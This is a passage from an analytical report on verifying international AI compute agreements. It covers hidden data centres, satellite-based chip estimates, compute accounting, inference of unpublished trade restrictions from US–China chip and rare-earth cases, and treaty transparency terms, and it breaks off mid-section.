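*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model in a data centre hidden under the sea, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the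 number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half-hour, and fixing a fault often requires somebody to unplug or clean a part by hand.

An underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need, and other governments can track them. Once the site was running, satellites probably could not detect its heat. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but only within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, so they would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters. A treaty could allow such sensors. Teague and colleagues argue that a state refusing them would attract suspicion, though a navy might refuse for reasons unrelated to AI.

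They think a state that wanted to cheat would do better underground or in a building disguised as an ordinary factory. This seems right, and it means the underwater case matters less than the timing of inspections. Inspectors have the best chance of finding a site while builders are working on it, so they will miss the best evidence if an agreement begins after a country has built its hidden sites.

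### Estimating the chips at one site

Outsiders can estimate the compute at a large site without going inside, as Cottier and Bye (2026) did for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

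Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment visible in commercial satellite images. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone buildings because they thought them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. An analyst who only counted buildings would have overestimated the site's compute.

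Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for turning cooling into power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. For the four buildings with dense cooling, the result was 286 megawatts.

Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were moving, and one building seemed to have water vapour above its towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the surrounding development zone. This gives an estimate of 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

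To work out which chips used that power, Cottier and Bye took estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They got about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Converting these to H100-equivalents gives the 81,000.

The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate could not contradict a Chinese declaration of 50,000 or 120,000. It is still useful because it would expose a declaration of 10,000 as too low, and Epoch AI needed little more than satellite pictures and staff time to produce it.

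Several of Epoch AI's inputs came from Chinese sources. Huawei disclosed the 910C's performance, a report on the development zone gave the occupancy rate, and a local government announcement indicated that the fourth building was complete but not yet running. If officials privately asked Huawei and the local government to publish less, Epoch AI could still see the cooling towers but would have to guess more of the rest.

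Horinger is also relatively easy to assess from satellite images because it is large and its cooling equipment is visible. Some Amazon data centres hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Even when Epoch AI measures a site well, it may not know who rents the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly treats satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements.

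### Checking what the chips are doing

A cap on training runs, unlike a cap on chips, requires evidence about use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how states might obtain it for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Companies would declare their large clusters and what they did with them. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

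- the company really did the work it declared;
- the declared models, data and code follow the agreed rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large undeclared clusters.

A state that cheats will choose whichever of these is easiest to evade, so excellent checks on declared clusters do little good if it can hide another cluster.

The approach relies on compute accounting, which traces all large-scale use of compute to permitted activities. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. The operator declares that 15 million went to a training run, 5 million went to serving customers, and the remaining 1.6 million were idle. The verifier re-runs random parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, to check that the work was real and needed as many chip-hours as the operator declared.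 Power meters show whether the chips declared idle were in fact idle. If the operator had secretly done another training run, the declared work would look slower than necessary, or the chips would have drawn more power than the declared work required.

Suppose these checks could miss 5 per cent of the chip-hours. That is equivalent to 500 chips running for the whole period at this data centre, or 42,500 across a country with 850,000 chips, which is almost as large as the possible gap in A's declaration. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a sizeable margin of error.

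Six proposed "layers" of verification could each, in principle, cover all four tasks alone. One uses security features inside the AI chips, which could sign a record of the code and data they ran. This would give the clearest view of a chip's activity, but such features have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

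Two more layers use separate devices, which states could add to existing chips and design for security from the start. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and analog sensors would measure physical signs such as power use. The remaining three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, an early frontier model, listed 287 contributors, and many people could expose a secret project of that size. But a government could use a smaller group, and AI systems may reduce the number of engineers it needs.

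The table adds several simpler methods to the six layers. Its last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What it measures | Access it needs | Readiness | How private requests could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code and data that the chips run | Secure chips and control of their basic software | Existing features probably too weak against a state | Hardly at all once secure chips are in place |
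| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices inside each cluster | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Officials could encourage delays in installing them |
| Analog sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power use and other physical signs | Sensors in data centres and computers both sides trust | Technical problems unsolved | Officials could encourage delays in installing or repairing them |
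| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Regular, confidential contact with staff | Could begin fairly soon | Managers could discourage staff from taking part |
| Interviews | Whether accounts are consistent | Staff willing to speak | Could begin fairly soon | Officials could tell staff what to say |
| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can collect | None from the host | Already in use | Little, though better secrecy would make it harder |
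| Inspections and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Entry to data centres | Could begin at once | Officials could suggest reasons to postpone visits |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips with well-protected digital keys | Needs more secure chips | Companies could leave chips disconnected |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and construction | None from the host | Already in use | Companies could publish less of the data that analysts need |
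| Electricity records | Large or unusual power demand | Data from power companies | Records exist, but sharing them needs agreement | Power companies could omit customers or answer late |

Most of the methods that could start soon depend on the host's cooperation. Satellites and intelligence already work without it but leave wide margins of error. Other methods could eventually rely less on cooperation, but they need years of development. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A government can promise that access in a treaty, but its officials and companies have to provide it day by day.

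Suppose A's treaty with B lets B's inspectors ask A's power companies for their records. An official in A then calls the companies and suggests that they check with the ministry before answering. The records arrive three months late, with two customers missing. By using electricity records, B avoided having to find out what officials had said about buying chips, but it now has to find out what they said to the power companies about those records.

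Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem aside. They assess technical feasibility without considering legal or commercial obstacles, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

A treaty can reduce the problem by making it a breach in itself to refuse or delay access, as the IAEA's board treated North Korea's refusal in 1993. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for deciding whether a government is responsible for a company's violation. A host government will usually be able to detect the violation before foreign inspectors do, so the treaty could require the government to report it. Failure to report would suggest that the government was complicit. This is more practical than proving that an official told the company to cheat, although a careless government would also fail to report.

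### What a correct count leaves open

Even if B correctly counts 100,000 accelerators entering A this year, as A promised, A's officials may have steered them all to one favoured company. Records of who received the chips would help B check this, but they would leave out companies that officials had discouraged from applying.

A count of the chips in country A does not show who can use them. A small company may be unable to rent time on chips even if the country has many, because a large owner might reserve them for itself or officials might advise the owner on whom to serve. The count also misses the compute that A's companies rent abroad.

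The number of chips does not show what they are used for, since the same accelerators can train a model to design drugs or weapons. Power measurements may help distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model, but Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse for rules that prohibit particular kinds of training. To check those rules, a verifier would need evidence about the data, code or resulting model.

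Counting is also a poor way to find out who caused a shortfall. If A promised to import 100,000 accelerators and only 40,000 arrived, three decisions could each have set the limit:

chips arriving ≤ the smallest of (buyers' orders, export licences, import approvals).

Suppose state A imports 40,000 chips from state B. A's companies may have ordered 90,000, of which B's government licensed 70,000 and A's officials approved 40,000. Or A's officials may have been willing to approve any number, but B licensed only 40,000. The import figures would be the same in both cases, so B would need evidence of where the chips had stopped, such as the reported stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong.

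### Two earlier promises about results

Governments have tried to get around unwritten barriers by setting targets for trade. In a confidential side letter to the 1986 chip arrangement between the United States and Japan, Japan acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have more than 20 per cent of the Japanese chip market within five years. American officials treated this as a commitment, while Japan maintained that it had only acknowledged the industry's expectation.

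A new arrangement in 1991 put the 20 per cent figure in the published text and set a deadline of the end of 1992. It also stated that the figure was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. The foreign share had been below 10 per cent in 1986. It reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, slipped below 20 per cent during 1993, and was above 25 per cent by 1996.

The target was therefore met, but the market share did not show why. MITI had been urging large Japanese users to buy foreign chips, and American threats gave them a reason to do so. Demand was also growing for personal computers, which used American processors, and South Korean memory makers, whose sales counted as foreign, were becoming more competitive. Chips that American-owned factories made in Japan counted as foreign too, because the target depended on who owned the company.

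Economists often call such a promise a voluntary import expansion. Critics objected that it replaced competition with a quota. If buyers have to reach a set share, foreign sellers have less reason to offer a good price, and the government has a reason to tell companies what to buy. Laura Tyson, an economist who later advised President Bill Clinton, defended the chip target as a way to open a market whose barriers were largely informal. She had a point, since American negotiators could not easily ask Japan to repeal an unwritten rule. But the target gave MITI another reason to issue the kind of guidance that made the market hard for outsiders to understand.

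In the 2020 "phase one" trade deal with the United States, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. This promise was about as easy to verify as a trade commitment can be, because the agreement listed categories of goods and used both countries' official trade data to determine whether China had complied.

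Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought about $289 billion of the $502 billion of American exports it had promised to buy, or 58 per cent. That was less than if it had kept buying at 2017 levels.

The figures showed the shortfall but not its cause. The pandemic had stopped most travel, which hurt American exports of tourism and education. Regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, one of the main aircraft China might have bought. Many analysts had considered the targets unrealistic from the start. Under the agreement, purchases were to follow commercial considerations, so China could argue that its companies had not wanted the goods. The United States did not open a formal investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

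Critics of the 2020 deal made much the same complaint as critics of the chip target. The United States wanted the Chinese government to interfere less in the economy, yet China could most easily meet the targets by telling state-owned companies to buy American soybeans and gas. Purchases it redirected from Brazil or Australia would have hurt those countries without increasing trade overall.

These cases apply to compute only by analogy, and they fit minimum targets much better than caps. A government can stay below a cap by switching chips off or blocking further imports, and it can do both under a published law. To guarantee a minimum level of imports, it has to make sure somebody buys the chips. If Country A promised to import 100,000 accelerators a year and demand fell short, Country B would rely on A's officials to telephone the purchasing managers again, this time to tell them to place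 orders.

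## Inferring a hidden rule from licences, delays and shipments

Country B might never learn that A's officials had phoned the purchasing managers, but it would see orders change. B can sometimes infer a hidden rule from such changes by listing the possible explanations, working out what else it would expect to see under each, and looking for evidence that distinguishes them.

Suppose A's licensing office takes a median of 110 days to decide applications for B's accelerators, but 25 days for Country C's. An understaffed office would probably be slow with both. Two explanations are likelier: officials may have a private instruction to hold up B's chips, or B's chips may be faster and need a longer review. If chip speed explains the delay, applications for C's fastest chips should also take about 110 days. If they take 25, a private instruction becomes the better explanation, although B still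 has not seen one.

### The American licence tables

The most detailed public data on chip licences come from the United States, although US law normally keeps such data confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released tables that BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had given Congress. They cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report on the documents, gives exact figures of 3,444,160 requested and 879,868 approved, with the approvals spread across 21 applications.

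EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names these buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These approvals add up to 572,000 chips, so about 308,000 more were for other buyers or under other licences.

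The figures suggest an American cap of 75,000 chips per buyer that BIS had not published. Seven of the nine approvals in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips, and the other two are smaller. The conditions in BIS's January rule limit a product's total shipments to China but set no figure for each buyer. A cap is a better explanation than every buyer in the seven approvals asking for 75,000, because J News Network reports that in December 2025 Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. The cap would have to apply to each seller or each legal entity separately, because ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from each of the two sellers. Nobody could have inferred the cap from shipments, because there had been none.

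BIS dated the tables 11 May and marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". Other evidence supports that label. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that no H200s had gone to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026), and Reuters reported in May that Nvidia had made no deliveries.

### Why 21 unused licences are weak evidence

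To see how much the absence of shipments reveals, suppose that nothing was blocking them and that each approved licence had a 60 per cent chance of leading to a shipment by 11 May. The 60 per cent is an assumption, not an estimate from data. If the 21 licences were independent, the chance that none led to a shipment would be

0.4^21 ≈ 0.000000004,

or about 4 in a billion. An observer who accepted this figure would be almost certain that something had blocked all of them.

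But the licences were not independent, because there were only two sellers. If Nvidia decided to wait until it had settled how to test the chips, all of its licences would go unused for the same reason. Treating the 21 licences as two independent decisions, one by Nvidia and one by AMD, gives

0.4^2 = 0.16.

An observer might start with even odds that a ban was in force and assume that a ban would stop every shipment. After seeing no shipments, the probability of a ban would be

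0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16) ≈ 86 per cent.

That is still fairly strong evidence, but it is far from conclusive. There may have been more than two independent decisions, since about ten buyers were also making plans. But Chinese companies watch the same officials and each other, so it would be a mistake to count each buyer as independent.

The assumed 60 per cent is also probably too high. On 16 March, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) described the first H200 licence as recently issued, so the oldest licences may have been only two or three months old on 11 May. Nvidia's chips also take a long route under the export arrangement, from TSMC in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, and then to China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report). The January rule also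 requires laboratory tests. If each seller had only a 20 per cent chance of shipping by 11 May, the probability that neither would is 0.8^2, or 64 per cent, and the probability of a ban rises only from 50 to 61 per cent.

### Which government stopped the chips?

So far "ban" has meant anything that would stop every shipment. Either China's reported instructions against buying H200s or American conditions that neither seller had yet managed to meet could have done that. Suppose an observer starts with a 40 per cent probability for each of these explanations and 20 per cent for ordinary delay. Either government's restrictions would certainly stop all shipments, and ordinary delay would do so 16 per cent of the time. After seeing no shipments, the observer should assign about 48 per cent to Chinese restrictions, 48 per cent to American conditions and 4 per cent to ordinary delay. The absence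 of shipments doesn't help the observer distinguish Chinese restrictions from American conditions, because either would have caused it.

To separate them, the observer needs evidence that one explanation predicts much more strongly than the other.

| Evidence | If China was blocking imports | If American conditions were the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chips pass American testing, then wait in Hong Kong | Expected | Unlikely |
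| Sellers with licences keep asking BIS to change the conditions | No particular reason to expect it | Expected |
| Shipments rise soon after China grants import licences, while American conditions stay the same | Expected | Unlikely |
| AMD delivers in the mainland while Nvidia cannot | Unlikely, if China restricts both | Possible, if only AMD has met the conditions |

Nvidia's spokesman emphasised the American side, saying that US review and licensing took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The same report quotes an industry analyst, Patrick Moorhead, who attributed the limited sales to Beijing's refusal to authorise imports. American licensing could have limited sales in some months and Beijing's refusal in others.

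According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter told the committee that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him proposed conditions for H200 sales in about early 2026. Teter reportedly shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, then passed their edits on to American officials. The document is a selective summary by members who object to the sales. If it is accurate, the conditions mattered to buyers, and at least some wanted the chips enough to negotiate. This is evidence against weak demand as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the final conditions were still holding up shipments in May.

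Shipments began soon afterwards, but slowly. On 14 July Kessler told the committee that "very few" had taken place. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that he was referring to Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The first reported deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The published American conditions had not changed since January, which suggests that China's import decisions caused the delay. However, the sellers might also have needed until August to meet the American conditions.

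Chips waiting in Hong Kong would be better evidence, but Kessler's testimony makes the reported stockpile of 600,000 harder to believe. If he was right, almost all of them arrived after mid-July. Yet Nvidia's sales for the quarter would cover only about 89,000. The licence tables raise another doubt. AMD had at least 300,000 of the approved chips, which leaves Nvidia with

879,868 − 300,000 ≈ 580,000

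at most in May. BIS approved more buyers later, so 600,000 was possible. But Nvidia would have had to ship a very large share of what its licences allowed while recording only a small part of it as sold. Some H200s could instead have reached Hong Kong without a licence. Even a stockpile a tenth of the reported size would suggest that Chinese approval was holding up sales in the autumn. It would not reveal what had held them up in May.

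The available figures suggest that both governments restricted sales. Sellers asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved about 880,000 by May. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s. American decisions therefore removed more chips, but China's reported limit was lower. The 3.4 million figure may exaggerate demand, since a seller that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

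Nvidia confirmed in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne. Unsold chips in Hong Kong could explain the halt, but so could an angry congressional committee. Like the absence of shipments in May, the halt is therefore weak evidence of a hidden rule, because an outsider can easily attribute it to either government.

### The truce disputes of 2025

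In 2025 the United States and China accused each other of breaking a trade truce, partly over licensing practice. On 4 April, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, which manufacturers use in car motors and many other products. The requirement covered exports to every country, but China announced it on the day it retaliated against new American tariffs.

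China and the United States agreed in a joint statement from Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days. China also promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. It soon suspended export bans on 28 American companies but kept the rare-earth licensing system. American officials believed that China had promised to allow rare-earth exports. China could reply that the licensing system applied to all countries and so was not a countermeasure against the United States.

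By the end of May, President Trump was saying that China had "totally violated" the agreement. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the Chinese were "slow-rolling" their compliance and that minerals had not arrived as expected. Both were judging China mainly by what it shipped. CLEPA, an association of European car-parts makers, gave some support to complaints about delay. In early June it said Chinese officials had approved about a quarter of the hundreds of applications companies had made since early April.

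But these figures did not establish that China was deliberately slowing exports to the United States. Chinese regulations give the commerce ministry 45 working days to decide on an application after accepting it. The deadline for an application accepted on 7 April, the first working day after the announcement, was about 11 June. A slow but lawful licensing office could therefore have approved very few applications by the time Trump made his accusation. CLEPA's members were also European, so their experience suggests that everyone faced delays.

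Chinese customs data provide a better test, because they allow comparison between countries. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, 74 per cent less than a year earlier. Exports to the United States fell by 93 per cent, to 46 tonnes. Excluding the United States, exports fell by about 71 per cent. Most of the fall was therefore worldwide, but it was steeper for American buyers.

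Higher tariffs could explain some of the American gap. But in June, exports to the United States rose to 353 tonnes, more than seven times the May figure, while exports to all other countries rose to about 2.4 times their May level. American tariffs had not changed much since mid-May, and the 45-day deadline applied to applications for every destination. The main change specific to the United States was a second round of talks, in London on 9 and 10 June, after which China said it would approve eligible applications. This makes political control of the licences quite likely, although the May figure is so small that a few large shipments could change the comparison.

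China's commerce ministry made its own accusations on 2 June, complaining that the United States had undermined the Geneva consensus with its guidance on Chinese chips, its restrictions on chip-design software and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas. BIS had issued the chip guidance on 13 May, one day after the Geneva statement, warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. Its press release at first referred to use "anywhere in the world", words that BIS later removed. In late May BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Cadence and Synopsys, requiring licences for sales to China.

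The American commitments in the joint statement concerned tariffs, and the text did not mention export controls. China's complaint therefore depended on the statement's general language about cooperation, or on something negotiators had said privately. China had a good case that the United States was acting against the purpose of the truce, but a weaker case that the United States had broken a specific promise.

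The software letters were easier to document than the Chinese licensing practice, because Cadence and Synopsys had to disclose them to investors. Their purpose was less clear. Cadence's disclosure cited the risk of military use, but the timing suggested retaliation over rare earths. Lutnick largely confirmed this after the London talks, when he said the United States had imposed measures while rare earths were not arriving and would remove the measures as China approved licences. BIS withdrew the software restrictions on 2 July.

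A Chinese analyst who saw only the dates of the letters could have suspected that they were bargaining tools. Lutnick's explanation strongly supported that suspicion. China never explained its magnet licences as directly, so the case that it delayed them for political reasons still relies on comparing shipments.

### Research on informal sanctions

Researchers have studied similar evidence in cases where China restricted trade during a political dispute without announcing sanctions. Darren Lim and Victor Ferguson, in *Informal Economic Sanctions* (2022), define an informal sanction as a deliberate disruption of trade for political ends that a government neither writes into law nor acknowledges. They studied China's response to South Korea's 2016 decision to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, and compared Korean industries and companies to find out why some suffered so much more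 than others.

Chinese authorities closed most of the supermarkets that the Korean group Lotte ran in China, often citing fire safety, after Lotte provided land for THAAD. Travel agencies reportedly received spoken instructions to stop selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. But Korean companies continued to sell memory chips to China, where electronics manufacturers needed them. South Korea's total exports to China rose by about 14 per cent in 2017, so an observer who watched only the total would have missed the sanctions.

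Much of this pattern fits two considerations: closing a supermarket harms China less than depriving its factories of memory chips, and a fire inspection gives officials a plausible reason to close it that is unrelated to THAAD. Lotte's case is the strongest evidence because so many of its shops failed inspections within a few weeks of the land deal. A general safety campaign should have closed many of its competitors' shops as well. Hyundai's falling car sales are harder to interpret, since angry consumers could have stopped buying its cars without any instruction from officials.

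The design is also limited to cases that somebody has already noticed, and disputes that cause obvious damage are easier to notice. Comparing industries within one dispute partly avoids this problem because it includes industries that escaped harm, but it cannot show how often China has restrained trade so quietly that nobody suspected a sanction.

Statistical studies of many countries include less publicised disputes. *Paying a Visit* (Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann, 2013) examined exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them, to look for shortfalls after a country's leader met the Dalai Lama. Exports to China fell by about 8 or 17 per cent, depending on the method. The effect appeared only in the later years of the period and disappeared within two years of a meeting.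 This is evidence of a pattern, but an average over many countries cannot prove that Chinese officials restricted trade with any particular country.

Christina Davis, Andreas Fuchs and Kristina Johnson tested one possible mechanism in *State Control and the Effects of Foreign Relations on Bilateral Trade* (2019) by separating Chinese and Indian trade according to company ownership. Imports by state-owned companies responded more strongly to political relations than imports by private ones. Like the evidence on Chinese banks and mortgage guidelines, this suggests that Country B should compare A's state-owned cloud companies with its private ones.

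### Australian coal

China's restrictions on Australian coal left clearer evidence. In October 2020, after months of political dispute, trade publications reported that Chinese officials had told power companies and steel mills to stop buying Australian coal. China published no ban, but imports had fallen close to zero by the end of the year.

Other explanations were possible. In earlier years China had limited coal imports from all countries to protect its own mines, and its officials had complained about the quality of Australian coal. A general import limit would have affected other suppliers too, but China bought more from several of them. In December 2020 the state-run *Global Times* reported that China's planning agency had let major power companies import coal without restrictions, except from Australia.

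Ships loaded with Australian coal also waited off Chinese ports for months. Then, in October 2021, during a severe power shortage, Chinese customs cleared about 2.8 million tonnes of it. Coal does not improve in storage, so a change in its quality could hardly explain the release. This strongly suggests that officials had been holding the coal back and relented when the shortage made doing so too damaging. Chips that waited in Hong Kong and then entered the mainland soon after Chinese policy changed would be similar evidence.

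Ferguson, Waldron and Lim's *Market Adjustments to Import Sanctions* (2023) compared coal with other Australian products that China restricted, and found that many exporters reduced their losses by selling to other markets. Australian coal went to buyers in countries such as India, Japan and South Korea, while China bought from other suppliers. Australia's total coal exports were therefore a poor guide to whether China had imposed a ban. An analyst needed figures for coal trade between Australia and China, preferably for each type of coal.

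The same problem would arise with accelerators. If A's officials blocked B's chips while demand elsewhere was high, B's exporters could sell them to other countries and report record revenue. B would find the restriction only by looking at sales to A.

### Companies that do more than officials ask

Companies' behaviour is a poor guide to the wording of an instruction when they over-comply, or do more than officials asked. A company that receives a vague warning may stop all purchases because it doesn't know which ones would cause trouble. Its competitors may hear about the warning and stop too.

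Suppose ten companies in Country A each plan to buy 10,000 accelerators from Country B. Officials in A ask two of them, which run government computer systems, to wait. Six others hear a rumour of a ban and cancel their orders. Imports fall from 100,000 accelerators to 20,000. The officials' request accounts for only 20,000 of that fall, and the companies' own caution accounts for the other 60,000, but B wrongly concludes that A has told nearly everyone to stop buying.

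The timing of the cancellations could help B tell a narrow instruction from a broad one. If the two government suppliers cancelled in the same week and the other six followed over the next two months, B should suspect a narrow instruction that spread by rumour. If all eight cancelled within days, a broad instruction is more likely. B could also look at companies with little to fear from A's officials, since these should be the least likely to do more than the instruction requires. Neither test works well with eight companies, and competitors sometimes stop buying at the same time for ordinary commercial reasons.

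Over-compliance happens with written instructions too. The American software letters required licences but did not formally ban every sale. Reuters reported that Synopsys nevertheless told its staff to halt sales and services in China because it initially read the restrictions as a broad prohibition. A Chinese official who judged the letter by the company's behaviour would have thought it stricter than its wording.

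B may learn more from how A's officials respond to the initial fall in orders than from the fall itself. If the officials see companies cancelling purchases they never meant to discourage, they can call them and correct the misunderstanding. If orders recover within weeks, the original request was probably narrow. If the officials know about the cancellations and do nothing for six months, B still cannot reconstruct what they said, but it has good reason to think they were content with the result.

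## Treaty terms that make unpublished rules easier to check

Country A owes country B no explanation of what its officials told companies, so B has had to infer this from delays, order figures and press reports. A compute agreement could require A to supply some evidence of what they were told. Most of the available models for such terms come from trade law. They already apply to chips as goods, but they extend only by analogy to other compute commitments, such as a duty to report data centres.

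### Publishing rules before enforcing them

Article X of GATT is the oldest model. *From the Periphery to the Center?* (Ala'i, 2008) traces it to a 1947 US State Department proposal that drew on a new American law about administrative procedure. The article, reproduced in the WTO's *Publication and Administration of Trade Regulations*, requires governments to publish trade rules "of general application" promptly and forbids them to enforce a new import restriction of this kind before publishing it. They must also publish agreements with each other that affect trade policy, which would arguably include a private understanding on how many H200s China will admit.

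Article X mostly does not cover instructions to single companies. *Administrative rulings*, a guide from the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, explains that a decision about one company is of general application only if it sets criteria for later cases. An American letter to Nvidia therefore probably falls outside the article, unlike the reported message to Chinese customs agents about all H200s. Governments may also withhold confidential information if releasing it would be "contrary to the public interest", which a ministry could claim about almost any information.

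Tribunals have also tended to avoid ruling on publication. The 1988 chip panel declined to decide whether Japan should have published its measures, because Japan had to remove or correct them anyway. The panel on Argentina's import restrictions did the same. A compute agreement should therefore make failure to publish a breach in itself and require whoever hears the dispute to rule on it.

China accepted a stricter duty when it joined the WTO. Under paragraph 2(C) of its accession protocol, in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), China may enforce only those trade measures "that are published and readily available". The United States would struggle to show exactly what rule Chinese customs applied to the H200 in January 2026, but under paragraph 2(C) it would only have to show that customs stopped the chips and that no published measure provided for this. The paragraph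 exempts measures involving national security from public comment, but not from publication. China could still try to rely on GATT's general security exception.

The protocol also requires China to publish its criteria for import licences and a list of every body that approves imports. It bars China from making import approval depend on whether a domestic company sells a competing product. In the H20 notices of 2025, officials reportedly asked companies why they had not bought local chips. Asking this does not by itself make approval conditional, but licensing H200s only for work that Chinese chips could not do would probably breach the protocol.

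The word "enforced" weakens paragraph 2(C), because officials have nothing to enforce if a purchasing manager stops ordering after a telephone call. The earlier *People's Republic Of China Market Access Memorandum Of Understanding*, which the United States and China signed in October 1992, handles this better by listing "administrative guidance" among the things China must publish before they take effect. The protocol refers instead to "other measures". That phrase can include guidance on the 1988 panel's reasoning, but a compute agreement would do better to name administrative guidance. Even then, a ministry could publish one line saying that chip imports need approval, and explain by telephone how to get it.

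China's record under these duties is mixed. In 1995 GAO reported that transparency was the most common concern among 33 American companies that answered its questions about access to the Chinese market. A year earlier, Chinese officials had told GAO staff that China had faithfully implemented the 1992 memorandum. By 1998 the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accepted that China had generally removed the explicit barriers it had promised to, such as quotas and licensing requirements, but said many administrative controls remained.

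After China joined the WTO, at least one city tried to follow the new rule. In November 2005, Changzhou announced that it would stop enforcing regulatory documents it had not first published, according to *Changzhou City Government Adopts WTO-Inspired Transparency Measure* (2006), a notice from CECC, an American government commission on China. But at a WTO review of China's trade policies, a WTO official said that every delegation had raised transparency, according to The Daily Star's *WTO wants more transparency In China trade policies*. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still has sections on publication among its specific concerns. In earlier editions, USTR complained that China published formal regulations more reliably than circulars and notices.

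Much of this evidence comes from American agencies and companies with an interest in complaining, though the WTO review suggests that others had similar complaints. Nobody has measured how much spoken guidance there was before or after each promise. Most likely, the duties changed China's written rules a good deal and its informal practice much less.

### Answering questions about a reported instruction

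The protocol also requires China to run an enquiry point, an office that answers questions about its trade measures. It should normally reply within 30 days, or within 45 in exceptional cases if it explains the delay in writing. Replies to other governments must be "complete" and give the "authoritative view of the Chinese government". According to the WTO working party that negotiated its entry, China promised to withhold information as confidential only on narrow grounds, such as demonstrable harm to particular companies.

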